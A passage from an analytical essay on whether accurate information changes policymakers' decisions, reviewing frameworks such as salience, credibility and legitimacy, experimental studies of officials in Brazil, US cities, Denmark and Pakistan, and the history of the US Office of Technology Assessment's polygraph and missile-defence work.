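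Testing this view requires cases in which an accurate finding was unwelcome, because both views expect officials to use a convenient one. Researchers have therefore run experiments on politicians' motivated reasoning, their tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits them. Even in these cases, a legislator who dismisses an opponent's study isn't necessarily biased. The ministry in Crawford and Sobel's model also discounts what it hears from an adviser with different aims, and does so rightly. Stronger evidence for the view would be legislators rejecting an unwelcome finding from a source they trusted when its findings suited them.

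## The view that information helps only when it fits the decision

A third view combines parts of the others. Its supporters think officials learn from accurate information, including some they dislike, but only if it answers a question they face, arrives before they choose, and comes from people they regard as competent and fair. Information can fail to meet these conditions without anyone acting in bad faith. For instance, farmers deciding when to plant need to know when the rains will start, so an accurate forecast of the season's total rainfall may not help them.

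### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The farmers' problem appears in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which sets out three properties that information must have to be usable. Information is salient if it bears on a choice that someone faces, at the right time and scale. It is credible if that person thinks it meets scientific standards. It is legitimate if they think the people who produced it were unbiased and considered everyone's concerns.

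All three are judgments that differ between audiences. State officials may trust a geological survey's study of a shrinking aquifer because the survey employs the state's best geologists, while nearby landowners think those geologists don't understand local conditions.

A serious lack of any one property can make a study fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, an international review, addressed questions that held little interest for the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over credibility, but in its early years participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists from their part of the world.

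Raising one property can lower another. If a regulator lets ministers help set the questions for a safety study, the study is more likely to produce information they need, but opponents can say politicians shaped it. If the scientists keep ministers out to protect their own reputation, they may spend two years on a question nobody in government needs answered. Bringing in manufacturers and campaign groups makes the process fairer, but these participants may widen the question until the answer no longer helps the regulator.

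Sometimes the properties increase together, as they did in southwest Nebraska. Since the 1970s, a local water district and the county's agricultural adviser have acted as go-betweens, working with farmers, state managers and scientists to model the aquifer. The farmers and managers choose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and the scientists combine peer review with measurements from local wells. By the late 1990s, some Texas districts without go-betweens wanted to restrict pumping but lacked the information to persuade their constituents. This comparison suggests that go-betweens help people build and use models. It is weaker evidence that they save water, and the states also differ in other ways, including their water law.

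A later article by the same group, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the three terms standard. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, but concluded only that efforts to apply science are "more likely to be effective" when they improve all three properties at once.

### Direct use and slow enlightenment

A study can also influence officials without fitting any particular decision. The sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished direct use, in which someone reads a study and applies it to a choice, from "enlightenment", in which research gradually changes how people see a problem. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes Weiss's 1977 observation that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". The committee choosing between hydrogen and battery buses might never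 cite a study of batteries. But after years of such studies, its members might start by asking where to put the chargers instead of whether electric buses work.

Conaway, who has spent a career linking research and policy, thinks this slow influence is probably far more common than direct use. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise other researchers for concentrating on direct use, in which a single decision-maker starts with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it.

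If they are right, a report that comes out a week after the vote may still influence the next one. However, mistaken findings can spread in the same slow way, and by the time they do, few people may remember where they came from or think to check them. Not all use of research is enlightening, either. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) lists seven meanings of "use", including political ammunition for a position already held and studies that officials cite as a reason to put off acting.

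### The honest broker

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. considers how experts should advise people who disagree about goals. He describes four roles. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them, and a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for one option. An honest broker sets out a range of options, so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values.

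When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive and needs only the facts, so an arbiter is enough. In a dispute like the one over abortion, facts won't produce agreement, and an adviser has to choose between advocacy and brokering. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who push for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

An honest broker can help even without new information about the risk. The regulator in the earlier example could only approve a technology, with an expected payoff of −4, or delay it and get 0. Suppose a broker points out a third option, a limited trial that yields +5 if the technology is safe and −5 if it is harmful. With a 20% chance of harm, the trial's expected payoff is 3, half the value of the 90% test. Blackwell's theorem compares sources of information for a fixed set of options, so it doesn't cover the benefit of adding an option.

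The German parliament's office, which leaves politicians to choose among options, comes close to Pielke's ideal. But a longer list of options takes longer to read, and a minister with two days to decide may prefer a recommendation.

### Officials who need help with the question

James Newport, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, complains that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and far less time finding out what officials need to know. Senior officials often can't say which risks they should be looking at. People who build AI forecasting tools have told Newport that users want help finding the right questions more than they want probabilities.

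Story argues in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that a tournament needs a question with an indisputable answer, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. But a government wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. Forecasters who wait for questions also can't warn of a danger that nobody has thought to ask about. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* similarly concludes that public markets attract enough traders only when a news story is already big, so they help people monitor known risks but not detect new ones.

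In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) asked why US intelligence agencies had not adopted crowd forecasts. The barriers they found included bureaucratic politics and ignorance. Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, suspects that forecasters flatter themselves when they blame either of these.

Even a forecast on the right question may not reach the minister as a number. Newport says that if an official puts a bare percentage in a paper for a secretary of state, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back during clearance as too technical. Newport has worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. In Newport's view, probabilities are mainly useful for exposing disagreement among the people who write the advice. If one official puts the chance of a fuel shortage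 at 50% and another at 90%, they have to explain the gap.

Newport counts the better-reasoned memo that results as a victory even if its final advice is the same, though in that case it can't improve the outcome of the decision. A better process may improve outcomes over many decisions, but Newport is reporting experience, not measurements. Newport and Story also both have a stake in the argument, because Newport runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which aims to sell forecasts tied to clients' decisions, and Story previously directed it.

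Other evidence from Britain supports the part of this view about questions. McAlary, Grama and Sigdel (2026), in *Government and academia*, interviewed more than 30 senior officials, academics and go-betweens, and found that departments were too often unclear about what they wanted from researchers. Departments publish lists of questions they would like answered, and a 2024 study cited in the paper found that 81% of these questions matched at least one existing grant from the main public research funder. Much of the relevant research may therefore already be under way, although a matching grant doesn't guarantee a useful answer. McAlary and colleagues add that officials and researchers will still need to define the right questions together, even with AI tools for summarising evidence.

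Explanations may also fit some decisions better than forecasts do. The Institute for Progress's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) quotes Story's account of what Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser in 2020, said about the Covid-19 pandemic. He said that some of the most useful material he received was a general explanation of what was going on, rather than a forecast, and that it helped officials think about their options. This is a second-hand report of one person's view, but it is at least consistent with Cummings's evidence to the official inquiry that models played no big part in moving the government towards lockdown, which Simmons reports in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models*.

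Newport replies that an explanation of how a virus will spread is also a forecast, just without a number. But people need the number to score it, and the confident experts who did worst in Tetlock's study could probably have given a minister a very clear explanation. The Swift Centre addresses this by having forecasters with good records explain their reasoning.

### A competition for policy briefs

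In 2026 the centre ran a competition to turn forecasts into advice. It supplied five AI forecasts, on subjects such as autonomous weapons, jobs in British finance and a possible crash in AI investment. Entrants wrote as advisers to a political leader, using a template a few pages long. They explained the forecast, set out up to three options with their costs and risks, and recommended one. Entries closed on 6 April, according to Effective Altruism's *The Swift Centre AI Policy Challenge*. The centre received 29 entries, including one on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips. Judges with experience in fields such as national security and energy graded them.

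The competition tested whether people could turn a probability into something like ministerial advice, but not whether a minister would use it. It also couldn't show whether the forecasts improved the advice, because no comparison group wrote briefs without them. The forecasts mostly concerned the next 18 to 24 months, so the judges couldn't know whether they were right. The centre also chose the five questions, which skipped the step Newport considers the main difficulty. It plans to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers, which would be a more useful test if someone recorded what the decision-makers did with the advice.

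### Uptake and accuracy

The 90% test is worth 6 to a regulator that can only approve or delay, if the regulator always acts on the result. Suppose instead that it acts on one result in four, chosen at random, and otherwise delays, as it would without the test.

**Expected gain = chance of following the advice × value of the advice when followed**

The expected gain is then 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. A perfect test would be worth 8, but at the same rate of use it would yield 2. Persuading the regulator to follow the existing test half the time would yield 3. A cruder test that is right 80% of the time and worth 4 would also yield 3 if its results were clear enough for the regulator to follow three times in four. In such cases, effort to get a test used does more good than effort to make it more accurate.

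The British government's Evaluation Task Force (2026), a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, reports that the share of major projects with good evaluation plans rose from 8% in 2019 to over 34% in 2025. Its new strategy concentrates on getting evaluation findings used, and it will rely partly on a survey to check whether use has increased.

Following advice more often helps only if the advice is good. The regulator loses 1 on average each time it follows the 55% test, so following it twice as often would double the loss.

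The gain also depends on which results the regulator follows. The 90% test gives a warning in 26% of cases. A regulator that obeys every warning and ignores every pass will seem to follow the advice about one time in four, but it gains nothing, because it would have delayed anyway. A survey that measured only how often officials followed advice could not distinguish this regulator from the one that gains 1.5.

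People can differ widely in how much they use the same advice. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes an experiment in which forecasters received high-quality advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely than non-experts to ignore it, and their forecasts were less accurate.

### Explaining failure afterwards

This view is hard to test because almost any failure can be made to fit it. When a ministry ignores an accurate report, someone can always say afterwards that the report came too late, answered the wrong question or left out the wrong people. Cash and colleagues leave room for such explanations by arguing that salience, credibility and legitimacy each have a minimum level, which varies between issues and over time. They have found no formula for balancing the three. *From regional climate models to usable information* likewise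 requires information to be salient, credible and legitimate "enough". Weiss's idea of enlightenment makes claims of success hard to test too, since a report's sponsors can say that it is still changing how people think.

People may also claim that information fits a decision poorly because it goes against their interests. Officials can call a finding irrelevant because they dislike it, and opponents of an assessment play up its uncertainties to make it less credible. The assessment then lacks credibility because people oppose it, rather than the other way around.

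*Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts* gives some evidence against blaming the users. Story notes that institutions that chose to try forecasting have often dropped it, although they clearly had no cultural objection to it. He infers that the forecasts weren't worth their cost. Poor fit would explain why institutions dropped forecasting, but so would inaccurate forecasts, or leaders who lost interest when they didn't like the answers.

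To test this view properly, researchers would need to measure fit before anyone knew what the officials had decided. They could ask officials to rate equally accurate reports for salience, credibility and legitimacy, then check whether the ratings predicted which reports influenced a decision. A stronger test would randomly assign officials to receive the same finding either as a bare probability or as a memo tied to their options. If both groups acted on the finding equally often, that would count against the view. So would a result in which the memo led to more action only when the finding suited the officials' existing plans, because interests would then explain the result better than fit.

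## Do officials change their beliefs and policies when shown evidence?

Several research teams have shown findings to mayors, councillors and civil servants and recorded what these officials did next. Most of these studies are randomised trials. They suggest that officials learn from evidence, at least when nobody powerful objects to it. But many never act on what they learn, and the strength of the evidence seems to matter less than the optimistic view predicts.

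### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, run with the help of a national association that most municipalities belong to. Brazilian mayors have wide personal control over local policy, so a mayor is closer than a legislature to the single decision-maker in Blackwell's theorem.

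One experiment measured officials' beliefs at the association's meetings in 2017 and 2018. It asked 764 officials, about half of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each official then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could exchange some of them for the result of a real trial of such a programme. Officials stated the most tickets they would give up, a computer drew a price at random, and they bought the result if the price was below their limit. This gave them no reason to misstate its value to them. The researchers estimated that the tickets officials offered were worth about $36 on average. The price was usually zero, so most officials saw a result whatever they had offered.

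Officials who saw a result moved about a third of the way from their earlier estimate towards it, though about a quarter didn't move at all. On average, they gave no extra weight to good news or to results that confirmed their views. They were worse at judging how strong the evidence was. A trial in Colombia had 1,420 participants and one in Jamaica had 130. Under simple assumptions, Bayes' rule would give the Colombian result about 11 times as much weight, relative to earlier beliefs, as the Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

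These officials changed their minds within minutes and had only lottery tickets at stake. The other experiment measured actual policy up to two years later. In late 2016 the researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A Brazilian presenter described trials of such letters, including the main estimate that the letters raised tax compliance by 12%, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them.

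In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been keener on collecting taxes than those who stayed away, so the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. The gap between those two groups was roughly 4 points, which they divided by the share who attended to get the 10-point estimate. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 21 points.

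Tax officials reported nearly the same increase as the mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. But the session may have worked simply by drawing mayors' attention to reminders. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well.

The result also fits the view that officials act on their interests. Local governments in Brazil were in a fiscal crisis, the mayors wanted more revenue, and reminder letters are cheap and politically harmless. A mayor who used research only when it was convenient would have adopted them too. The study also doesn't show whether the mayors made better decisions, because the researchers couldn't observe how many people paid their taxes because of the letters.

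### Trials that American cities ran themselves

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied cities that had even better reason to act on the evidence, because they had helped to produce it. From 2015 to 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, ran 73 randomised trials with 30 US cities. Each trial tested a "nudge", a small change in how a city wrote to people, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. City staff helped to design the nudges, and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began.

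DellaVigna and colleagues then spent a year following up on all 73 trials and found that the cities had adopted the nudge in 20 cases, or 27%. The cities adopted 30% of the nudges that had produced a statistically significant improvement, meaning one that chance would rarely produce, and 25% of the others. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of nudges with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but with so few trials that difference could be due to chance. The researchers, officials and others who forecast the results had expected a steeper rise, from 13% to 49%.

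A better predictor was whether the city had already been sending some version of the letter or email before the trial. If it had, it adopted the nudge in 14 of 21 cases. If the letter was new, it did so in 6 of 52. The paper's percentages imply the following numbers of adoptions:

| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the letter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
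| Letter was new | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

Cities that already sent a letter nearly always kept better wording, although 21 trials are too few to be sure of the pattern. They nearly always dropped new letters, however well the letters had worked. Two of the new nudges that cities did not adopt had improved the result by more than 20 percentage points.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia, the tendency to carry on with existing routines. An established letter already has a budget, a mailing date and someone responsible for it, so changing the wording is easy. For a new letter, someone has to arrange all of that after the trial. As this explanation predicts, cities that did not adopt a new letter sent nothing rather than a different version.

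The gap was just as large for emails and other electronic messages, so printing costs can't explain it. It also persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so differences between well-run and badly run cities can't explain it either. But nobody randomly chose which letters would be new, so the new and old letters may have differed in some way the researchers didn't measure.

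The researchers also asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful nudge. The officials gave the highest rating to senior decision-makers making it a priority, and low ratings to reminders and stronger evidence. One wrote that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, and that if a manager didn't expect it, "it falls off their priority list".

If the cities had adopted every nudge that had a positive effect, and the effects had lasted, the results they were trying to improve would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The nudges they did adopt raised them by 0.9 points.

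This count may miss some of the trials' influence. Cities reported using a similar idea elsewhere or running further trials of their own after 22% of the trials, and were more likely to do so if the original result had been significant. These indirect effects resemble what Weiss called enlightenment, but the only evidence for them is what city staff chose to mention.

The findings count against the view that information helps when it fits the decision. By the standards of Cash and colleagues, this information was salient, credible and legitimate, because the cities had picked the topics, helped to design the tests and seen the results for their own residents. Yet the cities left 23 of the 33 significant improvements unused. Most of those 23 lacked an existing routine that staff could add them to.

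### Why Brazil and the American cities seem to disagree

The two studies measured different things, although the Brazilian one seems to show that evidence changes policy and the American one that it hardly matters. The Brazilian figure of 10 points is the extra adoption that the session caused. The American figure of 27% is the total share of nudges that cities adopted, and the study had no comparison group of cities that didn't receive the evidence.

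A rough calculation brings the two results closer together. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminders as often as the uninvited group, about 68% of them would not have used them. The 10-point increase means the session persuaded about 15% of that 68%. American cities adopted a similar share of new letters, 12%. In both countries, most governments that heard about a useful new letter did not send it.

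Every mayor at the Brazilian sessions heard the same favourable findings, so the sessions can't show whether weaker findings would have persuaded fewer of them. The American trials' results varied from harmful to very good, but the cities' choices were only loosely related to them. Evidence could therefore prompt officials to act even if they pay little attention to how strong it is. The Brazilian officials' weak response to sample size also suggests this.

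Another likely reason is who received the evidence. Brazilian mayors could order their tax departments to send the letters. In the American cities, the evidence went largely to departmental staff, who said they most needed their leaders to make it a priority.

DellaVigna and colleagues also looked for inertia in the Brazilian data. They estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of municipalities that already sent a letter to add the features the presenter recommended, but only 3% of the others to make each change. The 42% estimate is very uncertain, and a model that doesn't rely on inertia fits the data at least as well. They also point to 41 development projects with American government funding, in which innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, though the projects that used one may have been cheaper to expand.

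### Misreading evidence

Officials who are willing to learn may still draw the wrong lesson. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video call. Only 21% were policymakers, defined as government officials, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff.

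Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary programme to raise school enrolment. They then saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals, and assigned probabilities again. They changed their estimates more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse, and they paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. These errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would justify. Participants were also overconfident, and their 95% confidence ranges for the true effect were 31% too narrow.

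If people count good news for more than bad, each new study tends to improve their opinion of a programme even when the results are mixed. They may then prefer a heavily studied programme to a better one that few people have studied. The Brazilian officials didn't show this optimism, so it may depend on the setting or on how researchers measure it. Vivalt and Coville found that people updated their beliefs more closely in line with Bayes' rule when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, which gives some support to the idea that the form of the information matters.

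The government officials in this study initially expected more from the programmes than the researchers did. They were also more certain of their expectations, though they said they knew less about the programmes. But they were no more biased than the other groups in how they responded to new results.

Whether private companies should provide public services is a question that divides Danish politicians along party lines, unlike enrolment programmes or tax reminders. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) chose this subject for *The Role of Evidence in Politics*. They emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 took part.

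Some councillors saw a table of parents' opinions of two schools. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but the raw numbers made the first look more popular. Other councillors saw similar figures for road maintenance. When the options were labelled only A and B, about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics.

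The researchers gave other councillors the same figures, labelled "public" and "private". Among those whose views the figures most strongly supported, 84% to 98% read them correctly, depending on the version. Among those whose views the figures most strongly contradicted, 38% to 61% did. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias.

Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias, so they also showed councillors one, three or five rows of figures on patients' recovery, all favouring the same provider. The bias was stronger with five rows than with one when the private provider did better, but the extra rows made no clear difference when the public provider did better.

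This is good evidence of motivated reasoning. Only the labels changed, so distrust of the source can't explain the result. But the councillors knew the figures were invented and gained nothing by answering correctly. They also had no "don't know" option, so some who found the arithmetic hard may have fallen back on their general opinion of private schools. In a real decision, their staff could have worked out the percentages for them.

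In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the Danish team, still expect evidence to change political attitudes in the long run. They argue that few Danish politicians can deny clear evidence for years and remain credible enough to win elections. An experiment run in a single questionnaire can't test this claim.

### Training and contact with researchers

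Training might help officials who read evidence badly. For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with an academy in Pakistan that prepares newly selected senior officials. A lottery determined which officials received a textbook on econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to tell causes from coincidences, and which received a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by an author of their book, wrote essays about it and discussed how to apply it in their work.

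The officials later chose between two policies the government was considering, computer laboratories in schools and treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms. They read a summary of a randomised trial that had found lasting benefits from deworming, and chose again. Among those with econometrics training, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The only ones who switched had expected a smaller effect than the trial found, so they weren't simply giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Officials who had studied the self-help book didn't respond to the trial, and some changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

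Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) reported the course's effects on official work a year later, in a presentation also called *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*. Of the 213 officials in the intake, 190 had taken part. Those with econometrics training were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies with trial evidence behind them, and they recommended three times as much money.

The course taught officials to value randomised trials, so it isn't very surprising that they came to favour policies that had been tested in one. Whether this improves their decisions depends on the alternatives. The training also halved the amount officials would pay for studies that only show correlations, which could be a handicap in technology policy, where trials are often impossible. A further trial, with 230 Pakistani tax officers, was designed to test whether the training increased the tax they collected.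 By January 2023 the researchers had gathered the data but not analysed them.

In the United States, researchers have tried giving legislators direct contact with scientists. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, an account by the team behind one such scheme, describes a pilot that matched researchers with ten congressional offices. The offices made 79 requests for help, such as briefings, speakers and analysis, on issues concerning children and young people. According to the team, a later randomised trial in Congress found that the scheme affected how much research evidence legislators used in legislation.

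That measures uptake, but a bill can cite good research without being a good bill or becoming law. Trials with state legislators have used outcomes even further from a decision. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) looked at legislators' use of research in public statements. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) measured whether legislators engaged with material about children's mental health and related problems, and found that economic evidence and local figures had different effects on the two parties. The same briefing may therefore get one party's attention but not the other's.

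### From reminder letters to new technologies

The researchers in Brazil deliberately chose a cheap and simple policy, a tax reminder, which hardly anyone lobbies against. The American cities had removed the political obstacles in advance. But a government deciding whether to license a new reactor or restrict exports of a computer chip faces companies and campaigners with a great deal to win or lose. Neither study can show how officials respond to evidence under that kind of opposition, which matters most on the view that interests decide policy. Both probably overstate how readily officials would follow an equally clear finding that hurt an important industry.

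Inertia may matter less in large decisions, however. If a city forgets about a new letter, it goes back to sending nothing, and few people notice. A minister deciding on a reactor application has staff working on it, and journalists and investors waiting for an answer. On the optimistic view, information matters most when the stakes are high, and trials of reminder letters can't rule that out. Where inertia does matter, it should favour evidence that officials can use within an existing procedure. A regulator might add a new test to its licensing rules fairly quickly, while a proposal for a new inspection agency waited for years, even if the evidence for the agency was stronger.

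High stakes can also bias the evidence. DellaVigna and colleagues cite research on 633 Chinese policies, including carbon trading, that the government tried in some regions before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. It extended 54% of them, twice the rate at which the American cities adopted nudges. But the choice of regions and local politicians' extra effort probably biased the results, so a minister who followed them faithfully could still be misled.

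The Danish experiment comes closest to testing a contested issue, but the councillors were defending an opinion about invented schools rather than something like a factory in their district. None of these studies examines a real decision with powerful interests on both sides. For such decisions, researchers have to rely mainly on histories of the institutions that tried to inform the decision-makers.

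## Did technology assessment offices change what legislatures decided?

The US Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced about 750 publications, on subjects from cholesterol screening to nuclear war. In November 1983 it questioned the scientific basis of lie detectors, and in April 1984 it published a paper doubting a planned shield against nuclear missiles. Both findings were awkward for President Ronald Reagan. The lie detector review contributed to a law that both parties supported. The missile paper damaged the office's reputation among Republicans, who closed it eleven years later.

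### How the American office worked

According to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair, its governing board, or its director in consultation with the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party.

The staff had more initiative than these rules suggest. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a critical study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes a Senate aide who complained that the office was always "lobbying" legislators to request studies. Board members' aides settled disagreements before the board's meetings, which lasted less than an hour on average.

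A full assessment took one to two years, cost about $500,000 and ran to 200 or 300 pages. A small team wrote it with help from outside contractors. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups, usually met three times to criticise the work, and as many as 100 outside reviewers might read a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept. The director then sent the board the report, with a memo on the main objections and the office's answers. The board had to approve the report before publication. Shorter "background papers" didn't need this approval, which caused trouble in 1984.

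The reports set out the advantages and drawbacks of policy options but recommended none of them. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in 2006 that many members of Congress want a trustworthy account of their choices rather than someone telling them what to do.

Listing policy options instead of recommending one makes the office's influence harder to trace. A historian can at least check whether the legislature adopted a recommended policy. But when a report lists four options, the legislature will probably choose one of them whether or not anyone read the report.

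### Neutrality as a way to survive

The office had to earn its reputation for neutrality. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of priority topics, which Congress disliked. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, won both parties' confidence by serving the committees and refusing to endorse legislation.

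In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bimber argues that the Office of Technology Assessment stayed neutral to survive, and that the structure of Congress encouraged this strategy. Experts who advise a president have one boss and can prosper by supporting that boss's policies. The office had dozens of bosses in two chambers and two parties. Siding with the Democrats would have given Republicans a reason to abolish it when they won a majority. Bimber's theory challenges the common belief that experts inevitably become partisan when they work close to politicians.

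Events in the early 1980s fit the theory. Republicans won the Senate in the 1980 election, and one of their new senators, Mack Mattingly, tried to end the office's funding. *Bring in the Nerds* (Graves and Kosar, 2018), which argues for reviving the office, reports that other Republicans stopped him. In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, described the office as highly credible to members of both parties.

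But an agency can be credible without being influential. Kunkle warned in 1995 that the office "risks becoming invisible" by avoiding controversy. The lie detector case is a better test of influence, because the office gave a clear answer to a disputed question and Congress later passed a law on the subject.

### Lie detectors

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, and an examiner infers whether the person is lying. In early 1983 the Reagan administration was preparing to use the test much more widely on federal employees, to investigate leaks and to screen people with access to secrets. In February the House Committee on Government Operations asked the office to review the evidence. The committee's Democratic chairman, Jack Brooks, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton, both made the request.

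The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) came out nine months later. The committee had limited it to whether the test worked, leaving out privacy and ethics. The advisory panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official and several psychologists. Government agencies that used the test supplied information and comments.

The office found meaningful evidence for the polygraph only in investigations of specific crimes, and the results there varied widely. It found only four studies relevant to security screening, in which examiners question people who are not suspected of anything in particular. All four had serious flaws, and the office concluded that research had not established the test's validity for screening.

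Congress then applied this finding to a different question, whether private employers should be allowed to use the test. Liddicoat (1985), in *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry*, cites an estimate that employers required half a million workers and job applicants a year to take it. Kennedy and the conservative Republican Orrin Hatch sponsored a bill to stop this practice. In a 1987 speech kept in CIA files, Kennedy quoted the office's conclusion that there was very little evidence that the test was valid for screening.

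The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the report on a revised version of the bill, quotes the conclusion too. The committee estimated that about 70% of private tests screened job applicants, 15% were random checks on staff, and 15% concerned a specific incident such as a theft. The bill banned applicant screening and random checks. It allowed tests after an incident if the employer had a reasonable suspicion, but the employer could not punish anyone based on the result alone.

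The committee also showed why screening is risky even with an accurate test. If the polygraph were right 95% of the time, it would wrongly label 47 innocent people as guilty in every 1,000 it tested. This figure implies that about 50 of the 1,000 are guilty:

- 950 innocent people × 5% = about 47 wrongly accused
- 50 guilty people × 95% = about 47 caught

About half the people who failed the test would therefore be innocent.

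The House had already passed its own ban by 254 votes to 158. The CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), an internal memo, records that the Senate passed its version on 3 March by 69 to 27, enough to override a veto. Reagan signed the final bill on 27 June 1988.

Congress might well have passed a ban without the office's review. House committees had found the evidence for the polygraph inadequate in 1965 and again in 1976. In the late 1970s the psychologist David Raskin, who thought the test fairly accurate in criminal cases, told a Senate hearing that in employment it might be "no better than flipping a coin". Members had introduced almost 50 bills on private employers' use of the polygraph since 1973, and 32 states had restricted that use by 1985. Employers could get round the state laws by sending applicants to a neighbouring state for the test, which was a good argument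 for a national law however accurate the test was.

The review is more likely to have influenced the form of the law. The House bill banned private testing but exempted two industries. The Senate bill instead distinguished between types of test, much as the office had done. Groups representing bankers, grocers, restaurant owners and other businesses opposed the House bill but supported the Senate's. The evidence seems to have helped the two sides find a compromise, though unions and employers might have bargained their way to a similar one without it. Science also didn't determine everything in the final law, which made exceptions for private security firms and drug companies (*Legal Trends and the Lie Detector*, 1988).

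The largest exception was for federal, state and local government employers, even though the office had reviewed the test because of plans to use it on federal employees. The Senate committee argued that the Constitution already gave public employees some protection, and that the Defense Department's rules prevented anyone from losing their job for failing a test. In 1999 Congress went on to order polygraph tests at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and in 2000 it extended them to about 20,000 employees (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The department later adopted a policy of testing for specific causes, which it expected to reduce the number of tests significantly (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

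The same finding therefore helped to restrain shopkeepers but not the security agencies. This fits the view that interests decide, because the agencies wanted the test and had powerful allies in Congress. A more charitable explanation is that failing to catch a spy does far more harm than turning away an honest applicant, so a legislator might accept many false alarms. However, accepting them makes sense only if the test helps to catch spies, which the office could not establish. Agencies may also value the polygraph because frightened people confess, a benefit the office had not set out to measure.

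Nobody seems to have studied the law's effects. Before it passed, the Senate committee noted that it had seen no evidence of higher losses from dishonest staff in states with a complete ban. This was a reasonable argument for trying a national ban, but a comparison of employers' losses and workers' dismissals before and after 1988 would have been much better evidence of whether the law worked.

### Missile defence

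In March 1983 Reagan called for research into defences that could eliminate the threat of nuclear missiles, which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, known to its critics as Star Wars. The Office of Technology Assessment hired Ashton Carter, a former employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study whether lasers and other weapons in space could destroy Soviet missiles in the first few minutes after launch. When Carter was about half finished, Senators Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, and Larry Pressler, a Republican, asked the office to publish the work before a hearing in April 1984.

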